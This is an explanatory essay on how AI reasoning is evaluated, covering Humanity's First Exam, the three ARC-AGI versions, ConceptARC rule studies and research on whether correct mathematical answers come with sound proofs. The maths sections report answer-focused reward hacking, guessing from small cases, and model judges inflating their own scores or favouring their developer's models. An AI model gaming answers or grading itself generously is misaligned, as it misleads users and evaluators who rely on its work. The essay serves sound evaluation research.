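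Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions that Kelly and colleagues released in November 2026, combines repetition and rewording in one score. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They scored 100% when one success among repeated tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

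The gap was far wider for weaker models. Among 12 models Kelly and colleagues compared in detail, the least consistent scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, but 18.6% when it had to succeed every time. So most of its failures were on kinds of task it could sometimes do, and a benchmark that allows several attempts would have hidden them.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, which favours questions that models answer unreliably.

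Consistency alone is also weak evidence of how an answer was reached. A model that has memorised an answer can repeat it perfectly, and a person who understands arithmetic will sometimes make mistakes. Lewis and Mitchell's altered alphabets were more informative because they chose a change that would affect one procedure and not the other.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 73% of the models' wrong answers on the exam to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Some of this is to be expected, since 316 of the 544 prompts included an image, but prompts with images still produced about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as those without. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. These results suggest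 that the models often misread the picture at the start and that more thinking afterwards could not correct the mistake.

### Do only the results matter?

Many users reasonably care whether a system works, not how. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true no matter how the model found the proof. The same applies, less strictly, to any result that someone can easily check before using it. Konigsberg also accepts that outcome evaluation is enough to judge whether a system does a task reliably under the conditions tested.

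The objection is much weaker when nobody checks each result and conditions change. Konigsberg gives the example of a medical system diagnosing a patient whose combination of symptoms is not found in the literature. A system that works out what the symptoms mean together may still reach the right diagnosis, while one that looks for similar past cases may not. Both could have had the same score on a test of common cases.

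Another objection is that a machine doesn't need to reason as people do. This is correct, and an unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a fault. People multiply in decimal and computers in binary, but the difference is harmless because both methods give the right answer for every pair of numbers. The difference between doubling and squaring matters because, although both turn 2 into 4, they give different results for 3. An evaluator should therefore ask whether a model's procedure will fail on cases that people care about, not whether it resembles a human one.

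Comparing a model's reasoning with human reasoning can still be helpful. Test makers usually have a particular rule in mind, and Mitchell argues that knowing whether a model has found the same rule helps predict how its ability will carry over to human settings. But a different rule may work just as well, and the only way to find out is to test the model on new cases.

The most serious objection is that a broad enough set of outcome tests would make process evidence unnecessary. This is true for measuring average performance in a stable setting, because a large random sample of the real work gives a good estimate of the success rate even if nobody knows how the model reaches its answers.

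Rare failures are harder to rule out by checking answers alone. If a model passes *n* independent random tests without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result would hold only while the model was given the same kind of work. Evidence about how the model reaches its answers can help testers look for failures where they are likely.

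A broad test also has to vary the right conditions. Hans would have passed tests on a hundred subjects as long as the questioner knew the answers and stood where the horse could see them. Pfungst exposed Hans by changing those conditions, which he had a specific reason to do. Broad outcome tests can expose shortcuts in AI models too, but someone has to suspect a particular shortcut before they know what to vary.

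## Do models that solve ARC puzzles find the intended rules?

Solving an ARC puzzle means working out a rule from a few examples, so these puzzles are a good place to check whether a model has found the rule its testers had in mind. Each example shows a grid of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver must make the same kind of change to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour and 0 for black. Here is a small puzzle of this kind:

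```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
before     after       before     after       before
0 3 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 5 0    0 0 0 0     8 8 8 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
6 6 6 0    6 6 6 0     2 2 2 2    2 2 2 2     0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
0 0 4 0    0 0 0 0     0 7 7 0    0 0 0 0     0 9 9 0
```

Most people would probably say that the top and bottom shapes disappear, which leaves only the 1 in the test grid. Removing the two smallest shapes also fits both examples, but in the test grid it removes the 1 and the 9s and leaves the 8s. The grader checks only the final grid, so both rules would have passed if the largest test shape had been in the middle.

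### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. AI systems had already beaten the best people at games such as Go. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough training can produce skill at almost anything. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two beginners reach the same level at Go, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

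The puzzles' design follows from the definition. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers to other puzzles doesn't help. The solver sees only a few examples and needs no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a sense of objects, number and simple geometry.

However, it is hard to decide how much experience a solver has had. A model that solves a puzzle from three examples looks efficient, but less so if it has already practised on a million similar puzzles.

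### Three versions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and has released two harder versions.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
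| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard setup), 100% (adapted setup) |

Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the original set, until OpenAI's reasoning models arrived. The preview of o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. The test has since saturated. Ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* from June to November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%, and none is higher.

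ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but requires longer chains of reasoning. A typical puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3%. Smaller models have also contributed to progress since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in the foundation's yearly competition, where the winning programs can run offline, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

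The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that practice explains part of the rise in scores. It keeps the official test puzzles private, but a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) quotes a reasoning trace from Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that models know the format. The prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which are ARC's usual colours for those digits. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much that material raised its score.

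### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple video games. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the testers rank the people who completed it by their number of actions, and a player near the middle of that ranking sets the baseline, *h*. A model that completes the level in *a* actions scores

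$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the last two scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from failure.

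The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how efficiently it uses experience, not computation. In September 2026, running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games in the standard setup cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game. Human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed.

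### What the two setups measure

The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface. It lets a model carry its written notes from turn to turn but discards its hidden reasoning after every action. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and that the setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one setup without any company's special features keeps the comparison fair.

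Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores from both a standard setup and an *adapted* one. The adapted setup, officially the Provider Adapter, preserves a model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this score from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

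Scores at different levels of reasoning effort help explain the gap. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. It could evidently learn the games with little reasoning as long as it retained what it had already worked out, so the standard setup tests note-taking as well as learning.

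The adapted setup is the better comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions. Mixing scores from the two exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's table gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the rise in the standard setup was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

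An action count also gives some evidence about how a model plays, because blind trial and error takes many moves. The game makers rejected any level that random play would complete more than once in 10,000 tries. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it must have been predicting what its moves would do. Its notes in the standard setup fit this, since they recorded positions, the lengths of moving parts, which control did what, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

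### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A right answer to a static puzzle gives limited evidence of how the solver found it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked models to state their rule along with the answer. The study follows advice from Mitchell, a member of the team, to separate performance from competence.

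The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". It has 160 puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. For comparison, they had answers and rules from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures.

The team read the rules and sorted them into three classes. An *intended* rule captures the concept the puzzle was designed around. An *unintended* rule fits the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average.

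The small puzzle at the start of this section is modelled on one of these tasks. One person's rule for the real puzzle was "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude's was similar. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the value of the colour's digit, and remove the first two. It fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. It also treats the digits as quantities, although they only stand for colours. o3 removed every shape of the smallest size, which didn't fit the examples. (In the small puzzle, that rule would wrongly leave the 7s in Example 2.)

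An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest digits (each digit stands for a colour), put them in numerical order and return the second. That works for a row such as 2 5 8, but for 5 2 8 it would return 5 instead of 2.

### Text and images

With text input and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people. The detailed analysis of the rules is based on runs in which the models could also write and run Python code. In those runs o3 scored 75.6%, and about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's right answers.

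The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. Excluding those rules raises the figure to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but asking people for clearer rules in a new study would settle the question.

Combining the rules given with right and wrong answers shows how often each model found the intended rule:

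| Model and input | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 scored about 20 points higher than Claude but found the intended rule no more often. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text puzzles can substantially overestimate a model's competence. This was true of o3 and Gemini, but Claude's score roughly matched how often it found the intended rule, because it solved puzzles with unintended rules about as often as it found the intended rule and failed to apply it correctly.

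Accuracy fell sharply when the puzzles were presented as images. Without tools, no model got more than 7% of the grids right, and only o3 improved much when it could use image-processing code. Yet all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape slightly out of place. Accuracy alone therefore understates how well the models could reason about these puzzles, because a large part of the problem was that they misread the images.

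### Is an unintended rule a fault?

A few examples never determine a single rule, so a solver that finds an unintended rule hasn't made a logical mistake. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. In science, a pattern no person would have noticed can be valuable. The comparison with people also isn't quite fair, because people saw colours and could not have used the digits. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as numbers.

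Unintended rules matter in practice because models that stated them got new grids wrong much more often. In the runs with text and tools, o3 produced the right grid for about 96% of the tasks where it stated the intended rule and 55% of those where it stated an unintended one. For Gemini, the figures were 95% and 54%. Some of this difference may arise because models state unintended rules more often on harder puzzles.

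Rules that depend on the digits would also stop working if someone chose different symbols for the colours. The researchers tested this in a small experiment with GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as ? and &. Its score fell from about 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. But as with the altered alphabets, the model may have found the right rule and lost track of the unfamiliar symbols.

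### Can we trust the rules that models state?

A model might describe a rule that it didn't use to find its answer. The researchers compared each stated rule with the grid the model produced, and the two matched in more than 90% of cases for every model, whether or not the grid was right. So the models weren't just making up plausible rules unconnected to their answers. The match doesn't prove that the rule came first, because a model could produce a grid and then describe what it had done.

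The type of rule a model states can also change between attempts at the same puzzle. When the team ran 48 tasks three times, overall accuracy hardly changed, but a model's rules fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of the tasks. The percentages for a whole set of puzzles are therefore more reliable than a conclusion about how a model solves any particular one.

Another check is to see whether a model can use the rule in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to do five other things with its rule:

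- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new examples follow it
- invent an example of its own
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

The models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five other tasks for only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five for 1% to 8%.

Even a model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and the study has no human scores for the five tasks, so we don't know how much people's scores would drop. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer ordinary puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tasks nearly twice as often.

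*PotARCin* also reports that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. The percentage itself means little, since a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer, but the errors show that a model can write down the right rule in one conversation and fail to follow it in another.

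### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that builds new puzzles from three parts: a scene, a way of choosing objects in it, and an action to apply to them. One puzzle's rule might be to recolour the objects inside a box, and another's to delete those above a line. The researchers made 100 puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts and checked all 1,600 by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids.

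Of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of a puzzle's ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

The model solved all ten grids more often than it would have with the same 63.5% chance on every grid (about 1% of the time), but less often than if it either knew a puzzle's rule perfectly or didn't know it at all (about 63%). It may often have had a rule that works for some grids and not for others, as unintended rules do. It may also have made mistakes while applying a correct rule; the researchers didn't ask for the rules, so this can't be ruled out. Faulty puzzles are not the main reason for the failures, because for 69% of the puzzles at least one model solved all ten grids.

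Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B just after it read a puzzle's three examples, and checked whether puzzles with something in common produced similar activity. For instance, they measured how often the activity for a puzzle about moving objects was closer to the activity for another such puzzle than to the activity for a different kind of puzzle. Chance would give 50%.

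| What the puzzles share | How often the matching puzzle is closer |
|---|---|
| Operation, such as moving or recolouring | 73.4% |
| ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout of the scene | 62.5% |
| Way of choosing objects | 57.7% |

These figures come from the layer where the operation mattered most. The first fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike, so visual resemblance explains little of it. The model apparently represented moving or recolouring in a general way that carried over between very different puzzles. This is a real abstraction, but not the one ConceptARC's designers organised their puzzles around. The researchers didn't alter the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed, so they can't say whether it relied on these groupings to solve the puzzles.

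### What about the strongest models of late 2026?

None of these studies tested the models that now lead ARC Prize's table. o3 is several generations old, and Qwen3.5-27B is small enough for anyone to download and run. The exact percentages almost certainly don't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

The newer scores put a rough limit on how often the leading models can be using unintended rules. If such rules still gave the right grid only 55% of the time, as they did for o3, a model that scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 could be using them on at most about 3% of the puzzles. The limit rises to about 7% if the model gets two independent tries at each puzzle, as ARC scoring usually allows. This is only an estimate, because a better model might find unintended rules that work more often, but it suggests that the problem has become much smaller on ARC's own puzzles.

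The limit can't show whether a model has become better at abstraction in general or has trained on so many ARC-style puzzles that it has learned which rules their designers tend to choose. ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence of general improvement, because its makers kept most of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. The leading models' scores on those private games rose from almost zero to the human baseline in six months. The foundation calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

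Models' weakness with images has lasted longer. In November 2026, errors in visual perception still accounted for most of their wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Repeating the ConceptARC study with pictures and the newest models would show whether models still find more rules than they can apply.

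## How often do correct mathematical answers rest on sound reasoning?

Mathematics is a good subject for checking a model's written steps, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or it doesn't. Here is a short invented solution to a problem that asks for the probability that two fair dice add up to 7.

1. Two dice can land in 6 × 6 = 36 ways. The order of the dice doesn't matter, so there are 36 / 2 = 18 different pairs.
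2. All the pairs are equally likely.
3. Three pairs add up to 7: 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4.
4. The probability is therefore 3/18, or 1/6.

The answer is right, but the first two steps are wrong. There are 21 pairs, because a double such as 4 and 4 is the same in either order. The pairs are also not equally likely, since a double is half as likely as any other pair. The errors cancel because no double adds up to 7. Correcting only the first error would give 3/21, or 1/7, which is wrong. For a total of 8, the same method gives 1/6 again, but the true probability is 5/36.

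An answer key would give this solution full marks.

### Ways to grade the steps

At mathematical olympiads, experts mark each solution, usually out of seven, using a rubric that sets how many points each piece of progress earns. A marker might give the dice solution one point for listing the pairs. Expert marking is slow, and experts often differ slightly. When Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark 48 olympiad solutions for *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, the two gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time.

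A grader can instead look for the first wrong step, which avoids having to decide how much credit the later steps deserve. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, tests whether models can do this on 3,400 solutions. However, the position of the first error doesn't show how serious it is, and a missing argument can't be marked as a particular step. The method also suits polished solutions better than raw reasoning traces, where a model may make a mistake and later correct it.

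Developers also train models to check steps. In 2023, OpenAI released a well-known training set for this purpose, PRM800K, with about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. The resulting checkers take little compute to run, but their errors add up over a long solution. A solution is sound only if every step is. A checker that accepts 98% of sound steps, independently of one another, will therefore accept a sound five-step solution 90% of the time and a sound 20-step solution only 67% of the time. Averaging the marks for the steps avoids this problem, but it would give the dice solution half marks.

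Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd labelled each step automatically by checking whether solutions continued from it reached the right answer. This method could approve the first step of the dice solution, since that solution goes on to reach 1/6.

A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. It is the most reliable grader, but someone has to write the proof in the checker's language, and a minor slip can make it reject an otherwise good argument.

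### Expert grading in 2025

In the best-known early study, *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They began that March, within hours of the problems' release, too soon for any model to have trained on them. Four experts with experience of olympiads or national team selection marked the solutions, with two marking each one independently. The researchers later added newer models, bringing the total to 11, and each model attempted every problem four times.

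The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Seven of the models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Some solutions assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold, and others called a crucial step "trivial" without proving it.

Leading models were already doing about as well as top human contestants on the AIME, which grades only the final answer. This contrast suggests that AIME scores overstated the models' ability to reason rigorously, but the olympiad's problems are also harder. Most of the olympiad problems ask for a proof and have no final answer, so the study couldn't measure how often a right answer came with bad reasoning.

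Petrov's team also found a case of correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly deduced that every even number satisfied the conditions, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Grading by the final answer alone would have given the solution no credit. The team attributed the error to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

In *Right Is Not Enough* (June 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues directly measured the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning. They collected 146 competition problems that have a final answer, along with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students judged whether every step followed from the earlier ones, and different experts reviewed each judgment in three rounds.

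| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection of forum problems | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 39.7% of their solutions were sound. Just under half of the correct answers therefore had sound reasoning, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 59%. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Among the flawed solutions, 59.8% contained a logical fallacy and 34.1% relied on guessing, for instance by checking a few cases and assuming the result held for the rest.

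Under the study's strict standard, a single unjustified step made a solution unsound, even if the claim was true and easy to prove. The dice solution and a correct solution with one gap would both fail. Guo and colleagues call correct answers with unsound reasoning reward hacking and blame training that rewards only final answers. That is plausible, since guessing from small cases is a good way to earn such rewards. But both models were trained this way, so the study has no comparison that could show the training was the cause.

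### Two studies from February 2026

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a range of models to generate several responses to each of 2,500 college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Human annotators found that 16.98% of the responses had a correct answer but a flawed derivation.

In the same month, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* on 14 models that each attempted 150 problems about logic, construction and spatial reasoning. Of the 2,100 solutions, 996 had the right answer, and the paper calls 66 of those (6.6%) "lucky guesses" because they got a process score of 3 or less out of 10.

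The process score starts with the share of steps that Gemini 3 Pro judged valid, using a short list of the assertions a solution needs. The score then falls by up to 3 points if the number of steps differs from the reference solution's, and by up to 5 points for the first error, with a larger deduction the earlier that error occurs.

Suppose a model's solution takes ten steps where the reference takes five, and only the first step is wrong. The solution gets 9 points for its valid steps but loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, leaving a score of 1, even if the model corrected the error immediately. A ten-step solution of the expected length whose only false step is the last would score at least 4, although that step might ruin the argument. The 66 solutions may therefore include some that were basically sound and leave out others that were not. The judge's scores also had a correlation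 of only 0.64 with human scores.

### Why these figures are not a trend

The share of right answers with bad reasoning was 50% in one study and 7% in another eight months later. Because the studies counted different things, this difference doesn't by itself show that the share fell.

| Study | What counted as bad reasoning | Who judged | Share of right answers | Share of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
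| Guo and colleagues | Any unsound step | Graduate students | 50% | 40% |
| Wang and colleagues | A flawed derivation | Human annotators | Not reported | 17% |
| Zheng and colleagues | A process score of 3 or less | Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 3% |

The problems and models also differed between studies. Even within the first study, the share of right answers with sound reasoning ranged from 0% to 58%, depending on where the problems came from. The figures show that right answers with bad reasoning were common enough to matter in 2025 and early 2026, but they don't show how fast the problem was shrinking. Measuring that would require the same experts to mark old and new models' solutions to the same problems, without knowing which model wrote each one.

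### Full marks at the 2026 olympiad

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are clearer evidence that models have improved, because markers give full marks only for a complete proof. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), scored all 42 in July 2026.

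Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system in the same week. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched it. Companies received the problems only after the contestants sat the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers marked its model's solutions.

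AI solutions had been marked less carefully the year before. In *A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator*, one of the olympiad's markers complained that company representatives had carried laptops around the closing party and asked for marks on the spot. Marks for human contestants depend on confidential marking schemes and discussion among the markers, which keep the standard consistent.

The 2026 results show that the main finding of *Proof or Bluff?* no longer describes the best systems. Sixteen months after most models had failed to earn 5% of the marks, several could write complete proofs for olympiad problems. But a perfect score on six problems doesn't measure how often the same models give unsound solutions to the questions people ask them every day.

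Research mathematics has no marking scheme to guide graders. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that in June 2026 the best AI model solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a test called First Proof. The organisers paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading the answers. Scientific American quotes one of the team calling such grading a "painful, thankless task". The graders accepted proofs with small, easily repaired flaws, as journals do, but some answers were so borderline that the final scores depended partly on judgment.

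### How Lean checks a proof

Later in 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems, and the developers released proofs in Lean for some of them. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes one from October, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In December, GeekRadar reported that OpenAI had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and had proved the main result in Lean.

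A much simpler theorem shows how Lean works. This one states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ k, b = 2 * k) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + k, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if *a* and *b* are each twice some whole number, then so is *a* + *b*. The next two lines name the whole numbers in the assumptions, so that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*k*. The last line gives *m* + *k* as the required number and uses `omega`, a tool for whole-number arithmetic, to prove that *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *k*).

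Lean expands all this into a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Each one must follow from Lean's basic rules, the stated assumptions or a theorem that the kernel has already checked. The kernel doesn't rely on the model that wrote the proof, or on `omega`. If the last line had proposed *m* × *k*, Lean would have rejected the proof, however convincing the explanation. It would also have rejected the first step of the dice solution, because nobody can prove that there are 18 pairs when there are 21.

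A proof that passes Lean's check is sound unless the kernel has a fault, which is unlikely. Readers still need to confirm that the formal statement means what its English version says. They should also check that the proof adds no assumptions, which is easy because Lean can list them. These checks take much less work than reading a proof of thousands of lines, although a statement that depends on many new definitions can be hard to check.

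A proof assistant's kernel checks only the finished proof. It would accept the same proof whether the model found the idea itself, took it from an obscure paper or received it from a mathematician, and however many attempts had failed first. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a system that makes 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly produce a valid proof, even though it gets an average of 999 attempts in 1,000 wrong. That failure rate matters when the system is used where no checker can discard the wrong attempts.

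A machine-checked proof also can't show how broad a system's mathematical ability is. Proofs of major open problems are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but developers choose which successes to announce and rarely say how many other problems their systems failed to solve. Measuring breadth requires testing systems on a fixed set of problems and counting failures as well as successes.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark for elementary logic, and tests 24 models on it. Models write or repair proofs in a very simple formal language, and a program checks them. The program ignores small notation slips, which formal checkers usually reject, and reports the first real error. OpenAI's o4-mini, reported to have scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, scored 6% on one proof-writing task,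 while o3 scored 22%. The newest models do well on the basic tasks, but none has solved the hardest ones.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models' proofs often contained inferences that the same models correctly rejected when shown them alone. The models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it consistently in a long argument, much as models that could state an ARC puzzle's rule sometimes failed to follow it.

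### Can models grade proofs?

Most mathematical answers from AI models are in ordinary language, and people can read only a small share of them, so evaluators often use another model as the judge. Early results were poor. Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade solutions, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. Two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, gave some solutions much higher scores than experts did. The experts gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5.

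The third judge, o4-mini, was much closer to the experts overall but favoured OpenAI's models by about 41%. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points, compared with the experts' 1.2, and so ranked o1-pro above the model the experts had placed first.

Models are also better at checking an answer than a derivation. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning correctly judged the final answer 89.6% of the time, but its overall verdict, which also covered the derivation, was right only 78.9% of the time. The gap was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before judging (91.5% and 88.6%). The researchers deliberately kept solutions that were hard to judge, so accuracy on ordinary solutions would probably be higher.

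By August 2026, models were fairly good at pass-or-fail grading of proofs when they could see a correct solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared five models with human experts on 200 olympiad proofs. The models agreed with the experts on 80% to 88% of the proofs, but a judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, because most of them were bad. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at a hundredth of the cost.

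Grayzel then had three cheap models judge 1,000 proofs. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three accepted it. The reported error rates imply the following counts:

| | Experts passed it | Experts failed it |
|---|---|---|
| All three models passed it | 265 | 45 |
| At least one model failed it | 76 | 614 |

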